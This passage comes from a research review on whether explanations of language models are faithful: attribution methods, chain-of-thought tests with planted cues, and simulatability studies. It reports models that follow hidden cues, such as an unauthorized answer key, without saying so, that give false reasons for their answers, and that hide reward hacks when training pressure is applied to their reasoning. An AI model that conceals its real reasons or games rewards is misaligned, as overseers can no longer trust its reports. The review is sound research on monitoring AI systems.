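There is also reason to doubt the choice of correct answers, because an example of the expected kind is a plausible cause of an output but may not be the real one. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) retrained GPT-2 on many subsets of its data and tested how well each method's scores predicted the outputs. The rank correlation was 0.01 for representation similarity, 0.39 for EK-FAC, and 0.06 for comparing gradients without the Hessian, so the Hessian mattered a great deal in this test. Retraining a larger model so often was infeasible, so for Olmo 3 7B and its reasoning-focused fine-tuning data, *LoRIF* gave the model one extra training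 step on the top-ranked examples and measured the rise in the answer's probability. The paper's own influence method scored 0.99% and representation similarity scored 0.14%.

In their one check that involved training, Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on only the examples that each method had selected. On emotions and sentence transformations, the subsets chosen by influence functions gave lower accuracy than those chosen by similarity, and on arithmetic the two gave about the same accuracy. This shows which examples are useful for teaching a task, but not what the original model would have done without them.

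### Retraining small language models

Removing one example from a language model's training data usually changes very little. Even when *MathaMAGICal* (2026) removed 1% of a 152-million-parameter model's training data at a time, the standard deviation of the resulting changes was only 0.08% to 1.1% of the loss. To measure such small effects despite the noise, Li, Le and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on just 1,024 examples and repeated each of 50 removals with 50 random seeds. Their estimates of the effects had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects.

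Removing groups of examples gives a clearer signal. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data, such as the claim that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. Researchers then removed the ten examples that attribution methods ranked highest for each entity and retrained the model. It repeated the falsehoods less often than when simpler baselines chose the examples to remove.

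In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most carefully controlled test. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular property, either one of four grammatical patterns or a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential training examples for each query contained the property.

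Most of these tests ranked training examples by how much more the examples influenced the correct sentence than an incorrect one. For models trained on the largest general corpus, 86% of the best influence method's top ten examples had the property for sentences like "There are few cars". The figure was at most 51% for question word order and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives like "himself". For facts it was 35%, and 26% when the training data came from Wikipedia. A keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, where the correct and incorrect sentences differ by one telling word.

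Many of the other examples were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive but could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of one method's top examples mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked high because the researchers rescaled the scores in a way that favors short texts.

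A low percentage therefore does not prove that the estimates were wrong, because a sentence about Warsaw alone may have helped. The results for facts are also harder to interpret than those for grammar, because filtering lowered accuracy on facts by less than 4 percentage points, which left only 52 usable facts for one model and 261 for the other. The researchers trained with a single random seed. They also removed whole groups of sentences, so they did not test the score of any individual example.

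### Verdicts

Classic research found that influence estimates often fail to match the effect of retraining, and this **holds in changed form** for small base models. On GPT-2, the estimates predict the effect of removing examples moderately well. The examples they select are usually relevant, but often not the kind a user would expect. Nobody has checked the estimates for the larger pretrained models against retraining, and none of these studies isolated the effect of depth, width or weight decay in a language model.

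The finding is **not tested** on instruction-tuned or reasoning models. A search found no published study that removed examples from such a model's training data, retrained it and compared the results with the estimates. The closest checks are Li, Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning on selected subsets and the single extra training step on Olmo 3.

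## Written explanations and how the model reached its answer

Influence functions and attribution methods explain an output with calculations, many of which require access to the model's weights. A generative model can also explain its answer in writing to anyone who asks. Researchers distrusted such explanations well before chatbots became popular. In 2020, Narang and colleagues trained the language model T5 to explain its answers, and warned that it "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) quoted that warning in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, an early attempt to test such explanations.

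### Classifiers that write a rationale

In one of the first experiments, *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for contradictions in the explanations written by a classifier. The classifier read two sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They took an explanation it had written, reversed its meaning, and trained another network to find a new second sentence that would make the classifier write the reversed version. For a first sentence about a man snowboarding in midair, the classifier wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" with one second sentence and "Snowboarding is not done outside" with another. From 9,824 test examples, they found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations, and estimated that about 443 of them came from realistic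 sentences.

Two explanations can contradict each other and both be faithful. Camburu and colleagues point out that a model might detect a dog in a picture when asked one question and miss it when asked another, in which case each explanation would accurately reflect what the model detected. This possibility is especially relevant to their classifier, which predicted its label from the explanation alone. The contradictions are therefore better evidence of inconsistent decisions than of unfaithful explanations.

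Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the connection between answer and explanation more directly, using a T5 model with 220 million parameters that they fine-tuned to write an answer followed by an explanation. When they added noise to the input, the answers and explanations broke down at about the same noise level. They also used gradients to find the words that mattered most for the answer, masked those words throughout the data and retrained the model. This damaged the explanations more than masking random words did, and masking the words that mattered for the explanation also damaged the answers.

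The paper describes both results as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The noise test is the weaker of the two, because noise severe enough to make the model write things like "a hamburger is a hamburger" would probably ruin two unrelated outputs as well.

### Planting a cue in the question

The most common test on newer models adds a cue to a question. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The experimenter asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

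Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. Their main result, as *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes it, was that cues such as an expert's suggested answer changed models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the written reasoning did not mention the cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of cue on two reasoning models. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The traces that left out the cue tended to be longer, so lack of space was not the reason for the omission.

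Young then ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions covered school and professional subjects and graduate-level science, and every cue pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in the cue. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning trace relied on the cue to reach its answer in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters made little difference.

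A second method gave a higher overall pass rate, 82.6%. It passed any trace that contained telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the rest to a panel of three other models. The table shows the percentage of traces that passed under each method.

| Cue | Judge | Telltale words, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
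| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer the automated grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but the judge found that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A trace can mention the opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. Whether such a mention counts as disclosure is debatable, but counting it moves the professor from the second-lowest disclosure rate to the highest.

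The wording of the cue may matter as much. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's judge, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, and Young suggests that more explicit cues may have raised the rates. Most studies put the cue in the user's message, but *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) varied where the same preference appeared in the prompt and how explicit it was, and found that faithfulness varied too. Readers therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless the study also reports the exact cue.

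People who see only the final answer learn much less. Using keywords alone, Young found that about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognized. A simpler explanation is that the models were told to select one answer, so many may have written little else.

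### Omissions and false reasons

An explanation can leave out a cue that affected the answer without giving a false reason. No explanation lists every influence, and some omissions are harmless. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but under 2% of helpful ones. If a helpful hint leads to a valid proof, the proof is still a good reason to accept the answer, even if the explanation doesn't mention the hint.

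This defense is weaker when the cue points to a wrong answer, as all of Young's cues did. An argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake, and a reader who doesn't know about the cue cannot tell from the trace why the model made that mistake. Even so, the test measures only whether the trace mentions one known influence, so it does not show that the rest of the trace is false.

Another problem is that Young ran each question once with each cue and once without, so an unsure model may sometimes have switched to the suggested answer by chance rather than because of the cue. Such a switch would count against the model for not mentioning a cue that had no effect.

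### Altering the reasoning trace

Cue tests check whether a trace leaves something out, while another kind of test checks whether the model uses what it has written. Suppose a problem requires 17 × 6 + 5, and the trace contains "17 × 6 = 102". An experimenter changes 102 to 112 and lets the model continue. If it answers 117, it used the written step. If it answers 107, it may have calculated the answer without the step or noticed the error and corrected it.

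Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude models in 2023. According to Young, they cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. The answer often stayed the same, which suggests the model did not need the trace for those questions. But this doesn't show that the trace misdescribed how the model reached its answer.

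A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other. It might use every line of its trace but not mention the professor's opinion, even though that opinion determined the first line.

Internal activations give further evidence that some of the decision comes before the writing. In an experiment described in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers called probes on a model's activations from before it had written any reasoning. At predicting whether the model would use a cue, these probes did as well as a language model that read the whole reasoning trace. Probes on activations from after the trace did better, so the writing was still relevant.

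### When the model needs the trace

A model can use a simple cue such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do the same with a complicated cue. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that if using a cue takes more computation than a model can do without writing, the steps have to appear in its written reasoning. They tested only Gemini models.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The simple cue was an answer in the question's metadata. The complex cue was a rule, such as an arithmetic expression, that the model had to work out to get the suggested answer. For each model, they chose 60 science questions that it could usually answer, since a model may be more likely to follow a cue on a question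 it cannot answer. Without this precaution, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the complex cue about twice as often.

They measured how often a model followed a cue without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no cue. For simple cues, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex cues, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex cues fairly often, but its trace almost always mentioned them.

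The results support the argument by Emmons and colleagues, but Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot distinguish between two reasons a model may ignore a complex cue. The model may be unable to work out the cue, or working it out in writing may make the model less inclined to use it.

They also compared how well models worked out various complex cues with and without a reasoning trace. Most models needed a trace to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points of accuracy from having one. Which cues require a trace differs between models and may change as they improve. But models mostly wrote out their use of a cue even when they could have worked it out silently. Silent use did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and type of complex cue. This is reassuring for now, but if the disclosure is a habit, further training could remove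 it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that cue tests measure a weakness that will disappear as models improve. If a model never follows the cue, there are no cases in which to check its explanation. The objection already applies to complex cues, which many models rarely follow. It does not yet apply to simple cues, because all eleven models still followed them more often than chance, and one of the newest had the largest silent effect.

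### How training changes what traces disclose

OLMo 3's developers published versions of the open model from several stages of training, so researchers can study more closely where disclosure comes from. Dhoot and colleagues gave four of these versions the simple cue on 100 questions, with 20 attempts at each question.

After fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning, the model followed the cue more often than at any other stage, but it was also the most open about doing so. It often derived the right answer, noted that the answer key disagreed, and explained that it was deferring to the key. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, the model followed the cue less often, but when it did, it was more likely to argue for the suggested answer and present the result as its own. Those traces omitted the real reason and gave a false one. A final stage of reinforcement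 learning, which rewarded correct answers, reduced cue-following further but did not restore the earlier openness. These results cover one family of models and one kind of cue, so other training methods may well have different effects.

Reinforcement learning can also directly reward a model for using a cue. Young describes another experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training made models exploit hints to earn rewards, yet their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Such training does not require the trace to explain where the answer came from.

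Training on the written reasoning itself may be worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's reasoning. The share of the model's reward hacks (shortcuts to a high score) that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in that run but stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure, so the pressure probably caused the drop.

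### Changing one fact in the question

Planted cues are artificial, and users also want to know whether an explanation accurately reflects how much each fact in an ordinary question influenced the answer. In an opening example from *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time, and none of the explanations in either case mentioned gender.

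Their method repeats this for each fact, or concept, in a question. GPT-4o lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The effect of a concept $C$ is the average change in the model's answers:

$$\mathrm{CE}(C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c' \in V} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the version in which the concept has the new value $c'$, $V$ is the set of new values, and $Y$ is the answer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are, and is zero if they are identical. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between the formula's value and how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. The best possible score is 1.

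One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with the measurements, and the rich man was checking the oven. It then asked who was "generally incompetent". The results were:

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentions | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
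| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The men's wealth strongly affected GPT-4o's answers and their actions hardly did, but its explanations always cited their actions and never their wealth. Its faithfulness score was −0.34. It almost always said that the answer could not be determined, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. Yet when the researchers removed the references to wealth, it frequently chose the man asking for help, although his action was as ambiguous as before. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline to choose when a question mentions social identity. Declining to choose may be desirable, but the model's explanation did not give the reason for it.

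Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.45, but no concept had much effect on its answers to this question, so there was almost nothing for its explanations to get right or wrong. The score probably reflects the statistical model, which shares information between questions, more than the explanations themselves. Concept edits can therefore also be uninformative when a model gives the same answer regardless of the edit.

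On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 had an average score of 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.50, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 and GPT-4o 0.34. With so few questions, the ranking is uncertain. On the bias questions, the plausible ranges for GPT-3.5 (0.42 to 1.00) and GPT-4o (0.24 to 0.86) overlap.

A medical case shows how an average score can hide a serious error. Claude was asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor checking those explanations would look at her vital signs and miss the factor that most affected the answers.

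The method depends on the quality of the edits. GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes, and some facts are hard to change independently. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent records. They also object that changing one fact at a time misses the effects of changing several together.

A model can also write its explanation as a list of scores, which can be compared directly with those from classic attribution methods. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three language models whether pairs of database records described the same thing, and how much each field or word had contributed to the answer. The models' scores were unstable and only weakly faithful. Methods that altered the records and observed how the answers changed, including one based on LIME, did significantly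 better but required many more runs. The models also gave largely inconsistent answers when asked how they had calculated their scores. But a hybrid method that used these scores to choose which alterations to try was about as good as the classic methods, with as little as a tenth of the computation.

### Whether a model can explain itself at all

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the statements these tests examine are not explanations. When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation would refer to the training data, weights or activations that produced the answer, and the model's reply cannot reflect that information if the model has no access to it. In Sarkar's view, asking for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt changes nothing, because the explanation is still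 only more output. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

Sarkar illustrates the danger with two New York lawyers who filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them. Sarkar proposes that a chatbot asked for an explanation should state that it cannot explain its own behavior, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

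Sarkar is right that a fluent reply carries no special authority, but goes too far in claiming that models cannot explain how they reached their answers. "I chose her because she is a woman" can be a true statement about what determined the answer even though it doesn't mention weights or activations. The model may also have more access than Sarkar allows. When it writes an explanation in the same conversation, its attention heads draw on the activations for the question and the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations were better guides to their behavior than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which would be surprising if the explanations had no connection to how the models reached their answers.

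The argument also applies poorly to reasoning traces, which are part of the process because the model reads them as it produces the answer. When the model cannot solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, some of the computation takes place in the trace.

### Verdicts

The finding that a written explanation can be convincing without being faithful **holds** for instruction-tuned models. The best evidence comes from Matton and colleagues, who edited concepts in only 60 questions and tested three commercial models from 2023 and 2024.

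For reasoning models, the finding **holds in changed form**. Current models still follow simple cues without mentioning them, but they disclose a cue in their traces far more often when they need to write out reasoning to use it. The disclosure rate also depends on the cue, the judge and the model's training. This evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with planted cues, so it is a weaker guide to how often traces mislead people in ordinary use.

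Neither verdict extends to base models. Dhoot and colleagues measured one, the base version of OLMo 3, and consider that result weak evidence.

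## Using explanations to predict what a model will do

Someone who understands how a model makes decisions should be able to predict what it will do with a new input. Researchers can therefore also test an explanation by showing it to an observer and checking whether the observer's predictions improve. Simulatability is how well an observer who has an explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs.

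### Students predicting two classifiers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the classic experiment with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a classifier would call a sentence from a film review positive or negative. Others predicted whether a small neural network would put a person's income above $50,000. Ten students took a second test with different data. In total, the experiment included 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

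Earlier studies had often made it too easy to predict the classifier's output. A LIME explanation includes the classifier's predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation of an output can read the output from it. Hase and Bansal never showed people an explanation of the output they had to predict. They also chose inputs so that the classifier was right on only half of them, because otherwise people could have done well by guessing the true label.

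Students took two kinds of test. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the classifier's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They then did this again with an explanation of the original output.

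The study compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME. Anchor finds a rule that nearly guarantees the output, such as the presence of a certain word. Prototype shows the typical example most similar to the input, chosen from a set, and Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the output flips. Composite combines the other four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The text and tabular columns cover the same predictions as the forward and counterfactual columns, grouped differently.

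| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on tabular data (*p* = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (*p* = 0.032). Even these could be due to chance, since about one in 20 comparisons would reach significance if no method worked. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may also have contributed to the gains. But the margins of error were mostly 8 to 12 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

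In one of the failures, neither LIME nor Anchor indicated that replacing three words would change the classifier's output. The classifier had called "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. It switched to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had given all three original words tiny weights. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made the output positive, which no longer applied once that word was gone. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right after people saw explanations.

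The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether the students' predictions were right. For text, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Composite explanations were among the highest rated, although they did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

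### A model simple enough to read

Another approach is to use a model so simple that people can see all of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation differed.

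Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw eight coefficients did worse than participants who saw none.

Seeing the coefficients did not help people catch large errors, so being able to predict a model evidently does not ensure that people will notice when it is wrong. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see this coefficient corrected the price less than those who could not. The difference essentially disappeared when a message on the screen flagged the apartment as unusual, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment.

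### Measuring the gain for a language model

Nobody can read a language model's billions of weights in this way, so the newer studies test the explanations that models write. They usually measure the simulatability gain, which is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Mayne and colleagues added a normalized version:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

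where $A$ is the observer's accuracy. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09. The most it could have risen is 0.30, so the normalized gain is 0.30. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives a normalized gain of 0.30, although it corrects only a third as many predictions.

Mayne and colleagues applied these measures to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They turned records from seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. A predictor then saw the question, the model's answer and a closely related question. It predicted the model's answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. For most datasets, the related question came from a real record that differed from the original in at most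 two features.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, each model's explanations raised the accuracy of predictions about its answers by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. The average normalized gain was 43% for questions about diabetes and only 6% for dilemmas about whom a car should spare. Some errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have produced a normalized gain of 78%, compared with 36% with the explanations.

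All five predictors were language models. No person made a prediction, so the study cannot overturn Hase and Bansal's result for people.

The study also leaves some doubt about where the benefit came from. The researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a normalized gain only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the replacements did. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models. In every family, the replacements provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasoning about the case that another capable model could have supplied, and a little came from knowledge that only the model had about itself.

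Depending on the model, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and the smallest models had the highest rates. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so a few such reversals may be random, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

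### People predicting GPT-4

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well as language models. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then guessed with GPT-4's explanation also shown. There were 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups.

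With explanations, participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5% that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence in their guesses rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so the explanations increased their confidence far more than their accuracy.

Two language-model judges seemed to benefit far more. Averaged over explanations from three models, the weaker judge gained 30 to 32 percentage points and the stronger one 15 to 16. The stronger judge gained less because it could predict many of the answers without help.

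The gap between judges and people may partly reflect how the researchers measured accuracy. They asked each judge whether it could infer the answer, and recorded how often it made a guess. On one type of follow-up, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was 0.405, worse than flipping a coin, which suggests that it often declined to guess. Some of its improvement with explanations may therefore have come from guessing more often.

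The judges were poor substitutes for people. On the questions that people answered, the judge's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises the related concern that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanations.

Participants also wrote down how they reached their guesses. The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up. They sometimes misled participants when they contained a persuasive detail that did not determine GPT-4's answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

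### Highlights turned into sentences

People cannot easily compare a saliency map with a paragraph of reasoning because they look so different. A later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), presented both as text. Three small instruction-tuned models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method found the sentence or word of the passage that most affected each answer, and a template turned the result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". A judge, GPT-5-mini, used either this statement or the model's own explanation to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage.

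The table shows the gain in percentage points, counting only predictions that matched the model's answer exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

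A randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy on Llama by only 4.5 points, so the attribution method had picked out something useful. But the result depended heavily on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions, the highest-scoring sentence raised accuracy by only 3.9 points, while the model's reasoning still raised it by 17.9.

A more basic problem with these gains is that the judge's published prompts contain both questions but not the passage. Any explanation that quotes or describes the passage therefore gives the judge information that only the model had. For example, one question was about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and the judge first guessed 1890. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage discussed only an Office of Western Medicine, the judge correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. It may have done so because it learned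 about the passage, without learning anything about the model.

Another experiment in the study fits this interpretation. Llama's reasoning also improved the judge's predictions of the other two models, by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama.

### Summaries and medical advice

Nobody could predict the exact wording of a generated summary, so researchers need a looser standard for longer outputs. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided each explanation into separate points. If GPT-4 Turbo explained that a summary should include the key event and any quotes, its summary of another article with a key event and quotes should include them too. They measured precision, the share of an explanation's points that appear in the new output. Six students checked for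 these points, three for each task.

Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. The researchers suggest that models are better at describing a general skill than decisions that depend on detailed knowledge. Small changes to a medical question can reasonably change the advice. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if they mention a new caffeine supplement, it may tell them to stop taking it.

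The study had no condition without explanations, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped. Almost any summary of a news story includes the key event, and a reader would expect that without an explanation. The researchers also instructed the model to explain its summaries in general terms, and general points are easier to satisfy. The low medical scores are also less reliable, because GPT-4 Turbo correctly divided only 57% of the medical explanations into points, compared with 96% for news.

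### Unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations

People usually want an explanation when a model has done something they did not expect. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) builds a test from such cases. An AI agent searched models' responses to mostly real user prompts for odd behavior, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code and said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

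A predictor then read the original conversation and judged whether an edit would change the behavior. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less.

Five predictor models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, tried to predict what Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B would do. None predicted better with the Qwen models' explanations than with the conversation alone. After training on thousands of reports of what had caused their behavior, both Qwen models gave new explanations that helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

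Tools that read the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not help the predictors either. Their output often mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior, but almost never connected the two. One tool describes activations in sentences, and its descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

Reasoning traces could mislead in the same way. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. But when the researchers moved the show from first on the list to last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Anyone relying on the trace would have predicted that the move would make no difference.

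### Why the results differ

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast between Mayne and colleagues' results and those of Karvonen and colleagues, who suggest this themselves. A patient record has only a handful of features, and a model that bases its answer on blood sugar for one patient will probably do so for the next, so an explanation that names blood sugar helps predict the next answer. An odd response in a long conversation has many possible causes, and the explanation may not mention the one that an edit changes. Karvonen and colleagues also deliberately selected surprising behavior, which is harder to predict.

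Prediction accuracy also depends on how the new questions are chosen. In Hong and Roth's study with people, accuracy before any explanation ranged from 36% to 82% depending on how the researchers constructed the follow-up question, and the change with an explanation ranged from −2 to +6 points. If a follow-up barely differs from the original question, people do well by assuming that the answer will stay the same. If it changes a condition that the explanation doesn't cover, the explanation doesn't help. Limpijankit and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the explanation when it wrote the new inputs, which favors inputs that the explanation covers.

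Stronger predictors have less room to improve, and they may already know what the explanation would have told them. This accounts for the difference between Hong and Roth's two judges, but not for the small gain among people, who were wrong almost 40% of the time and could have improved a lot. A large gain can mean only that the predictor was weak or lacked the passage. Comparisons are most informative when the predictor sees everything the model saw, as in the studies by Mayne and Karvonen and their colleagues. Those studies found modest gains on structured questions and none on surprising behavior.

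### Verdicts

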